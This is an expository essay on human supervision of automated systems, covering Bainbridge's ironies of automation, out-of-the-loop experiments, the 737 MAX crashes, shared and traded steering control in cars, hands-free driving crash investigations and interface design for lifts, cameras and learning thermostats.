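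Her skills decline as well. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. People who don't practise lose their sense of how large an adjustment to make and when, so after a year of watching she may perform like a novice. If the temperature starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the reactor is faulty or she has overcorrected. She once had the skill, but Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire them.

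The controller may also be masking a fault. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens a valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements like this and that they "fail obviously". Otherwise the operator takes over when the process is already in trouble and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

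Checking a computer's decisions is no easier for an operator than watching a temperature. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can't verify that it is following its rules. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, which would make it strange to rely on her judgement to check the computer.

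Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She mentions this in discussing why skill matters to people, where she observes that a skilled operator knows she can take over if necessary. The operators may have wanted to keep that confidence, or they may have been bored.

### Experiments in which the automation fails

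People who have been supervising automation do worse when they have to resume the task than people who were doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied it with a navigation task. People worked with an expert system, a program that draws its advice from stored rules, until the system failed. The experimenters varied how much control people kept over the decisions before the failure.

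People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after the failure. The delay was associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who had kept an intermediate level of control lost less awareness than those who had handed over all control. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information. If they are right, a better display would solve only part of the problem, because a person can read every figure on a screen without having to work anything out.

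Another experiment complicates this explanation, because it found that awareness doesn't always fall when a machine takes over a decision. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people do a simulated control task, varied how the work was divided between person and computer, and made the automation fail several times. Performance in normal operation improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people then recovered less well from failures. When the computer chose between options, people had higher awareness and a lower workload, perhaps because they were freer to look around.

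Experiments of this kind are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis to test what they call the lumberjack effect ("the taller the tree, the harder it falls"). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate the effect with a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). If the effect holds, surgeons with a more automated version should perform better while the system works and worse if it fails.

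Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions to compare. If performance improves with every step, tau is (3 − 0)/3 = 1. If one pair shows the opposite order, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as tied, and an experiment with no significant differences scored 0.

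| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. The workload results varied too much to be statistically reliable, and the awareness results barely reached statistical significance. Tau measures only how consistently results moved in one direction, so a tau of −0.34 could come from failures that slowed people by two seconds or by two minutes.

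The meta-analysis found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Such a boundary suggests that designers can automate a diagnosis fairly safely as long as a person still chooses the treatment. This hypothesis is reasonable but has little evidence behind it so far, because apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and the researchers looked for the boundary after they had seen the data.

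### Students and nuclear operators

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task shortly beforehand. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results don't carry over to professionals in complex workplaces. They looked at the four experiments in the meta-analysis that used people other than students, such as air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and found hardly any sign of the trade-off. One experiment showed better routine performance with more automation, one showed worse, and two showed no difference. None showed a loss of awareness.

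Those zeros are weak evidence, though. One experiment had six participants and another had three in each condition. With so few people, even a large effect can fail to reach significance, and the ranking method then counts it as no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had also worked on the 1999 experiment. By their account, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results, but he wanted researchers to refine the levels rather than abandon them, partly because designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a model that predicts poorly is no use to designers, however convenient it is. They described a workshop for people who automate oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

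They also ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system under four conditions, from fully manual to highly automated. During the tests, a valve failed to close. The crews handled the fault about equally well in all four conditions, and their measured awareness rose with automation (partial eta squared 0.30).

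Wickens and colleagues object that this was not a proper test. The valve broke, but the procedure system kept working, so no crew had to work without it. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment didn't measure routine performance. It measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning discounted.

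The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. Bainbridge worried about operators who overlook faults in the plant while the automation keeps running, and the experiment is relevant to that worry. It provides much less evidence about what happens when the automation itself stops working. Each crew also went through several scenarios with a valve fault, so after the first they were probably expecting another, whereas the operator in Bainbridge's account has waited a year. The crews' reports deserve more weight than they received, at least as evidence about experience. Either these professionals noticed a real loss that the other measures missed, or they felt less in control while performing just as well.

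Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces. It is also open for most users of generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to acting, for nearly a billion people. It says that researchers have established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators in bounded domains. "Trained" overstates the preparation of students who had an hour or two of practice, but they did have one well-defined task and a measurable right answer, which someone asking a chatbot for advice often doesn't have.

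### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are among the best-known cases of pilots failing to overcome automation. They don't fit Bainbridge's account neatly, because the software involved, MCAS, worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. When a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

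On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to Indonesia's official accident report. The captain countered it more than twenty times with a switch on his control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released it. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch more briefly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

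The crew had the authority to stop MCAS, since two switches between their seats cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had used these switches on the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The captain also had the skill to hold the aircraft level for several minutes. Above all, he lacked information. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail from moving the wrong way by itself, but doing so did not stop MCAS. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, which suggested quite different problems.

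The crew also had little time. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and deal with it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board, knew more, because Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines after the first crash to use the cut-off switches if this happened. The pilots did so, which left them to move the tail with a hand-turned wheel. But the aircraft was by then flying so fast that the force of the air kept them from turning it. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagree about the part the crew's skill played. The Ethiopian report blamed MCAS, while American and French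 investigators said the report paid too little attention to how the crew had managed the aircraft's speed.

MCAS followed its rules on both flights, so an engineer could say that the sensor failed and the automation didn't. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) side with the operator, who cares about what the automation does and will regard harmful behaviour as a failure whatever its cause. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, makes a related case for focusing on what the cockpit conveys to the crew about the automation's state and behaviour. Even a light marked "MCAS active" might have helped the pilots of Flight 610, but only if they had already been told what MCAS was.

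Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to move the tail so far that pilots couldn't counter it with the column. These changes gave pilots back some control without requiring more attention or skill from them. Van Paassen and colleagues are less satisfied, because the new version adds conditions to an already layered set of rules, and a crew may need to understand each new condition.

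### Practice, returned work and limits on commands

Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that is impractical. A very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. She expects operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

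Her reasoning about skills is sound, but she doesn't report a trial showing that practice made operators better at taking over. Practice also helps mainly with faults people have foreseen. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies. The Lion Air crew, for example, could not have learned that MCAS existed by practising hand flying.

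Adaptive automation is meant to build the practice into the work. A report from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines it as changing the degree of automation in real time in response to conditions like poor performance or a high workload. The report describes it as a promising way to counter lost awareness, complacency and fading skills. Bainbridge describes an early version in which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was already flying.

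That version protects people when they are overloaded but doesn't help when they are bored. To preserve their skills, the system would have to return work to them during quiet periods, before anything goes wrong. It would also have to make clear who is doing what, because otherwise the person and the system may each leave a task to the other. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

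Evidence from pilots suggests that the right moment to return control to a person depends on the problem. In a study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the problem was outside the aircraft, such as bad weather. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think, so returning the controls to them then would have been a mistake.

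A designer can also leave one important decision with the person permanently. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual operation, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots made more tracking errors in manual operation than with either kind of automation, and responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This is direct evidence that leaving a decision with people can keep them alert, at least over the length of an experiment. But someone who makes the same decision hundreds of times may start to make it by habit, as users of AI agents sometimes do with permission prompts.

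Aircraft makers have also had to decide whether to let automation override a pilot's commands. In normal operation, the flight computers on Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it beyond 67 degrees, however far she moves the stick. The computers on a Boeing 777 or 787 make the controls heavier as the pilot approaches such a limit, but she can exceed it by using enough force.

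Airbus's rule helps a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead, because she can pull the stick all the way back without working out how close she is to a stall. Boeing's rule helps if the designers set the limit wrongly for the situation, or if the pilot would rather risk damaging the aircraft than hit the ground. Both rules depend on the sensors. In October 2008, false sensor data led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down twice off Western Australia, and more than a hundred people were injured. The MAX pilots were formally free to overrule MCAS but still crashed. Accident records can't easily show which rule is safer overall, because the two companies' aircraft differ in many other ways.

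### When intervention makes things worse

All these remedies assume that it is good for a person to be able to step in. But when an automated system is very reliable, stepping in may do more harm than good by adding delay and new mistakes. This is a serious argument for leaving routine decisions to the machine, because control rooms now handle more data and alarms than operators can comfortably follow.

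Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. An operator reviews them all and catches 8 of the errors, but also changes 1% of the correct decisions to wrong ones. That adds about 100 mistakes, so the total rises from 10 to about 102. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she catches would have done more than about twelve times as much harm as each mistake she adds. This may well be so in a nuclear plant, where a missed fault could be catastrophic and an unnecessary shutdown is only expensive.

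Experiments give the argument some support. Bainbridge cites one in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer only added to their work. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people and the computer did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did it alone. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) compared three levels of automation in railway signalling, a more realistic setting than most. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when trains were disrupted, and their performance was most consistent at the highest level. A middle level brought much of the benefit, possibly at a lower cost.

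However, the signalling system was still working when the timetable broke down, as was the procedure system when the valve stuck in the nuclear simulator. Both experiments support using more automation to handle problems outside the automation. They don't show how well people would cope if the automation stopped or began to make wrong decisions. An operator who has learned that she should rarely intervene will have had little practice at intervening.

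Whether an operator can take over also depends on how quickly the fault develops. Bainbridge advises leaving a fault to the operator only if the operator can safely spend several minutes working out what is happening. For faults that develop within seconds, as some do in a pressurised water reactor, even an attentive and practised operator is too slow, so the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't achieve that, and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the plant.

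## Sharing and handing over the steering of a car

When a partly automated car starts to steer the wrong way, its driver may have only a second or two to correct it, whereas Bainbridge would allow a plant operator several minutes. The driver's chance of correcting it in time depends partly on what her hands were doing beforehand. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, they take turns steering.

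*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction between sharing control and handing it over to Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea vehicles. A driver can do both at once, sharing the steering with the car while handing over the speed to adaptive cruise control, which slows for the car in front. A warning chime doesn't count as shared control, because the driver still has to decide what to do and do it alone.

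### Steering against a spring

Shared control feels rather like having a spring attached to the wheel. In its simplest form, the rule is:

automation torque = stiffness × (target wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

Torque is turning force, measured in newton metres (N m), and the target angle is the steering wheel angle that would keep the car on the automation's planned path. Suppose the stiffness is 0.2 N m per degree and the target is 5 degrees to the left of where the driver wants the wheel. To hold the wheel where she wants it, she must resist a torque of 0.2 × 5 = 1 N m. If her hands are 20 centimetres from the centre of the wheel, this takes a force of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. If she lets the wheel move 2 degrees towards the target, the torque falls to 0.6 N m. If she lets go, the wheel turns to the target angle.

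The stiffness therefore determines how much the driver and the automation each influence the steering. At a tenth of that stiffness, she might hardly notice the guidance. At ten times, she would have to hold back the equivalent of 5 kilograms, and overriding the automation would be hard work. No single setting suits both a driver who has misjudged a bend and an automation that has missed a cyclist, because guidance stiff enough to correct her mistakes also makes it harder for her to correct the automation's.

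In traded control, the driver doesn't have to keep pushing, because the automation stops steering once her torque passes a threshold. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) set this threshold at 0.2 N m, which the driver in the example would reach at a disagreement of only one degree. The automation gradually resumed steering after the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. This is convenient if she has finished her correction, but steering along a straight road takes very little torque, so the automation may resume while she thinks she is still driving.

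### The Delft debate

David Abbink and Joost de Winter, both at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argued about shared and traded control in front of students for about ten years before they published the debate. Abbink defends shared control, De Winter defends traded control, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Abbink thinks that the problems of supervising automation, such as lost attention and fading skills, come from handing tasks over (traded control) rather than from automation itself. Under shared control, a driver keeps her hands on the wheel, so she can feel what the car is about to do and correct it early. Abbink compares this to riding a horse, where horse and rider learn about each other through small forces. He accepts that traded control works in airliners, but pilots are selected and trained for it, and they usually have more time.

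His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. The drivers who were sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, but all those who had handed it over drove off the road.

De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure just before a curve is very rare, and that horse riding is difficult and dangerous. He thinks shared control brings only small benefits. In one simulator study he cites, it reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. The drivers also went faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which would offset some of the added safety.

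He also doubts that drivers can always feel what the system is doing. In the formula, the torque is zero when the driver and the automation agree, so the driver can't tell from the wheel alone whether the system is on. She can tell when they disagree. For example, if the car begins to overtake and she means to stay in her lane, they push against each other until one gives way. A driver who finds this annoying may switch the system off.

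De Winter's main argument is that people make mistakes, so a system that needs their input is still subject to human error. He uses Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator experiment on emergency steering to work out what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Arrangement | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
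|---|---|
| Automation steers | 10 |
| Shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

These differences are large, but the experimenters disconnected the steering wheel while the automation steered, so the driver couldn't intervene. The 10 collisions are the 10 cases in which the automation was wrong. The calculation is a good argument for briefly taking control away from people when a machine is much better at a task. It provides little evidence about ordinary traded control, in which the driver is supposed to notice an error and take the wheel back.

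Abbink and De Winter each concede points to the other. Abbink accepts that traded control is the best solution once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is active. He also has no objection to automatic emergency braking, which acts when a person would be too late. De Winter complains that this concession removes the best example of traded control from the debate. But he accepts that inattention and overreliance are critical weaknesses of traded control. He also grants that in the emergency experiment, shared control led to fewer collisions when the automation steered wrongly or did nothing.

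Petermeijer suggests that researchers disagree about whether shared or traded control is better mainly because they have different roads in mind. On a simple road, the car can ask for help well in advance, so traded control should do better. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system of 2021, for example, worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, so that it could give the driver 10 seconds' notice. On moderately complex roads, nobody knows beforehand how much time the driver will have to take over, so it is safer if she is already steering, as in shared control. In dense city traffic, she may have to switch off either kind of automation and drive herself.

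This is a sensible compromise, though de Winter and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. Few experiments have compared the two arrangements directly. In one test-track experiment that did, the automation steered close past a parked car, and drivers preferred shared control even though they had to push against the automation. Petermeijer also notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. After months of shared control, a driver might stop paying attention even with her hands on the wheel.

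### Twenty-four drivers and a missed motorcyclist

George and colleagues, who include Abbink, compared the two arrangements in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were students and researchers at the university. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h. To pass slower cars and motorcyclists, participants had to move into the oncoming lane and back.

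After some practice and one drive without automation, each participant did four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. Each drive lasted less than two minutes. In all eight, the automation followed a path that led to a collision with a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. No alarm sounded, but the experimenters had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

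After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". George and colleagues based most of the statements on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for meaningful human control. They also recorded how participants steered, and predicted how the two arrangements would differ. The table gives the differences expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied.

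| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the automation's error | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |

All four results match the predictions, but four other predicted differences did not appear, including a difference in how much the driver and the automation pushed against each other over the whole drive.

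The two largest differences call for caution because George and colleagues measured reactions and takeovers differently under shared and traded control. Under shared control, a takeover began whenever the driver and the automation pushed against each other, while under traded control it began when the driver's push disengaged the automation. A driver who kept a firm grip while the automation tried to turn the wheel could count as having reacted before she noticed the motorcyclist. Time to collision, which doesn't depend on these definitions, suggests that shared control gave people a real but smaller margin of safety.

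Participants also gave shared control higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had made no predictions about them.

Slower reactions went with higher ratings of sufficient control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). George and colleagues had expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control.

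One explanation the researchers consider is complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and react late. They doubt it because shared control had both higher ratings of felt control and faster reactions than traded control. But their statistical model already allowed for the difference between the two arrangements, so this objection isn't decisive. A driver could feel more in control and react faster with shared control than with traded control, yet react more slowly on the shared-control drives where she felt most in control.

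They also suggest that people who react late have to make a bigger correction, which makes them feel that they have done more. This is plausible, but the greatest force people used on the wheel had no clear relationship with their ratings of control (p = 0.67).

The result could also be due to chance. George and colleagues tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would not be unusual. If the result holds up in a larger experiment, it would cast doubt on using drivers' feeling of control as a sign that they are ready to act.

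Only one of the 15 predictions succeeded, and its statistical support was stronger (p = 0.001). The less people and the automation pushed against each other, the more people felt that the car understood their intentions, even though the automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. George and colleagues conclude that carefully tuning the forces may be enough to make drivers feel understood. Manufacturers might find that useful, but it could also give drivers a false idea of what the car will do next.

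George and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a trial of their method. They note that the participants were few and alike, that driving in a simulator feels less risky, and that single questions can't capture ideas as complex as control or responsibility. They add that feeling in control doesn't prove that a driver has control. They also deliberately kept their versions of the two arrangements simple. For example, the traded version had no audible request to take over.

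Another limit is that participants experienced a failure on every automated drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. The experiment can't show how people would react after six months without a failure, which is when Abbink expects shared control to help most.

### Who drivers think is in charge

Participants in the Delft experiment felt fairly responsible in both arrangements. George and colleagues point out that the experimenters had told participants they were responsible, which was apparently enough to make them feel that way, even though the automation's limits may have made it harder for them to act on that responsibility. Other people may hold drivers responsible too. Abbink cites a survey in which people blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash after a sudden automation failure.

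Outside the laboratory, a driver may also have to work out which kind of automation she is using. Mode awareness is knowing which automated functions are active and what they leave to the person. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who's in charge?*, studied this with 20 drivers on public roads around San Francisco. In their modified Volvo, a Level 2 mode helped with steering and speed, and the driver remained responsible throughout. A Level 4 mode, available only in dense traffic, locked the steering wheel, offered apps such as YouTube on the central screen, and gave the driver up to a minute to take back control when the traffic cleared. A test driver in the back seat faked the Level 4 mode by operating the car with hidden controls.

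Before setting off, participants received written and spoken explanations of both modes and of their responsibility in each. They drove for about 90 minutes in rush hour. In interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 correctly described their responsibility in both modes, and most felt responsible in both.

In the Level 4 mode, most drivers recognised that the car had high or full control of the driving, but many still felt responsible. Ten mentioned being in the driver's seat, and four mentioned being able to switch the system on and off. In the Level 2 mode, some felt less responsible because the car steered so well that they hardly seemed to be needed. Feeling too little responsibility in Level 2 is much more dangerous than feeling too much in Level 4, because a driver who stops watching the road may miss a stationary lorry. Watching the road unnecessarily only keeps the driver from doing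 something else, such as watching a video.

Some drivers felt that the Level 2 steering assistance was competing with them, and took this as a sign that the car was ready to take over and they could disengage. This counts against Abbink's expectation that forces on the wheel will keep people involved. Drivers can apparently interpret the same force either as shared steering or as a sign that the car can steer without them.

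Novakazi and colleagues conclude that perceived control influences both felt responsibility and mode awareness. Their interviews support a connection but can't show which causes which, because people were explaining their feelings after the drive. The Level 4 results suggest the connection is fairly weak, since many people felt responsible for driving they knew they weren't controlling. All the drivers were new to the car, so some of the confusion might disappear with practice.

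Experience doesn't seem to entirely remove drivers' confusion about how a system responds when they steer. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American car owners who regularly used partial automation. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping when the driver steered within the lane, much as in shared control. The Tesla and General Motors systems stopped steering when the driver did this, as in traded control. Owners watched a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other, then said how their own system would respond. Most owners of every make thought it would stay on.

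This was wrong for Tesla and General Motors owners. A driver might move over slightly to give a lorry more room and then relax her grip, thinking the car is still helping to steer. Unless she notices the change on the display, neither she nor the car may be keeping it in its lane.

The design still seemed to affect what people would do, even if they misunderstood it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports owners' responses to videos of a car overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American research organisation where Mueller works.) When the pickup drove steadily but close to the lane line, Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would pass it without holding the wheel. When it had been weaving, they were 48% less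 likely. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about holding the wheel.

One possible reason, according to IIHS, is that drivers avoid steering if they have to keep switching the system back on afterward. Owners of different makes may also differ in other ways, such as how cautious they are or why they bought the car. People who say in a survey that they would take hold of the wheel may not do so on the road.

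### Two crashes in hands-free mode

Crash investigators can sometimes compare what drivers believed with what they were doing. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two collisions in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, which killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph at night. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

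The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had been "definitely paying attention to the road", according to the company's notes, although he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He didn't recall any alerts, but the car's records show that it alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds, he looked ahead three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

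The Philadelphia driver told police that her car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph, but it was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. She had been drinking, and the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone.

The two statements may not accurately reflect what the drivers believed at the time. People who have just been in a fatal crash have reason to present themselves well, and the NTSB could not interview either driver. But the investigators concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation.

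The drivers may also have lacked information they needed. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because false detections could make it brake suddenly for no reason. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road but did not specifically mention this limit. A driver who had watched the car slow behind moving traffic for months could reasonably but wrongly expect it to slow for a stopped car.

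The driver-monitoring camera may have added to the false confidence. The system treated a driver as distracted only after she had looked away for 5 continuous seconds, and even a very short glance at the road could restart the count. When investigators tested a similar car, the system also classified looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as looking through the windscreen. A driver who knows that her attention is being monitored might take the absence of a warning to mean that she is paying enough attention.

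BlueCruise stays on when the driver steers. In the IIHS survey, this design seemed to encourage drivers to stay involved. It can't have helped much in either crash, because hands-free mode let the drivers stop touching the wheel, and Abbink's argument for shared control assumes that drivers keep their hands on it.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up repeated short glances away from the road and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone. The European New Car Assessment Programme already gives its top safety rating only to cars whose systems detect repeated glances. The NTSB also called for stronger federal guidelines and performance standards, but it can only make recommendations. A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism,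 which was largely about how Ford had designed the system to work.

It is hard to say how common such misunderstandings are. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, but the NTSB thinks the regulator's crash data are probably incomplete. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. US rules don't require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and without Ford's help neither the NTSB nor the police could have established that these two cars were using BlueCruise. In other crashes, investigators may have only the driver's account of whether the system was steering.

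## Controls for household devices, robots and office software

Drivers of partly automated cars often can't say how the car will respond when they move the wheel. Lift passengers can usually predict what the lift will do, though it does nearly all the work of moving them. A passenger presses a button to choose her floor, can see which floor the lift has reached and can predict that it will stop at hers. If she presses the wrong button, she can choose another floor on the way, and if she gets out too early, she can go back. Many automated devices make at least one of these things harder: stating a goal, seeing the machine's state, predicting its next step, correcting it midway or undoing the result.

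### Six rules, a lift and a camera

Shneiderman offers designers six interface rules, which he calls the Prometheus Principles after the Greek god who gave people fire. He also describes a lift and a phone camera as examples of good design. He doesn't match them to the rules one by one, but they fit roughly like this:

| Rule | Lift | Phone camera |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent interface for forming, expressing and revising an intention | Up and down buttons outside, floor buttons inside | One large button takes the picture |
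| A continuous display of the objects and actions that matter | A panel shows where the lift is | The screen shows the picture she would get if she pressed the button now |
| Rapid, incremental and reversible actions | She can add another floor on the way | She can zoom or refocus before the shot, and crop or brighten the picture afterwards |
| Feedback that acknowledges each action | The button lights up | A mark appears where she taps to focus |
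| Progress indicators | The floor number changes as the lift moves | A clock runs while she records a video |
| A report that the job is complete | A tone sounds and the door opens | A small copy of the new picture appears |

The rules matter most when the automation makes a mistake, as the camera example shows. Suppose a woman is photographing a friend who is standing just behind a bush, and the camera focuses on the bush. Because the screen displays the picture continuously, she can see before she presses the button that her friend is blurred. She taps her friend's face, the camera refocuses, and she sees at once whether that worked. She only has to indicate whom she wants to photograph, which the camera couldn't work out, and she doesn't need to know how far away her friend is or how to adjust a lens.

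If she notices the blur only when she gets home, she can brighten or crop the picture, but she probably can't bring her friend into focus. Correcting the camera while she is taking the picture is therefore more useful to her than editing the picture afterwards. But the live picture has no sign that she can tap to move the focus.

The lift does less well at making actions reversible, since many lifts don't let a passenger cancel a floor after pressing the button. This hardly matters when an unwanted stop delays her by a few seconds. Shneiderman's lift also has override controls for firefighters and removal crews, so some users have more authority than others.

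None of the six rules explicitly requires a machine to show what it will do next, although Shneiderman wants systems to be predictable. A lift can do so few things that passengers don't need to be shown its next move. A machine that changes its own settings is much harder to predict.

### Thermostats that learn

A simple thermostat holds the chosen temperature until someone turns the dial. The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, builds a weekly schedule from the changes residents make. If its motion sensor detects nobody for about two hours, it switches to a setting for an empty house.

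For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought such a thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. The study is old and covers only the first version of the product. Most participants were enthusiastic about technology, and 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men. Less enthusiastic residents would presumably have found it no easier to use.

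Most of the participants liked the new thermostat, largely because they could adjust it easily. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. She changed the temperature on the new one from her phone, and it gave her more control even though it was far more automated.

The Nest thermostat's learning feature caused most of the trouble. One man said in February 2012 that his Nest worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter when she came to stay. The thermostat then repeated the change every day, and he told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

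He could still set any temperature he liked, but he couldn't tell the thermostat whether he wanted it just for today or from now on, because he turned the dial the same way for both. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception that the software should not learn from. They acknowledge that people may not know at the time whether a change is an exception.

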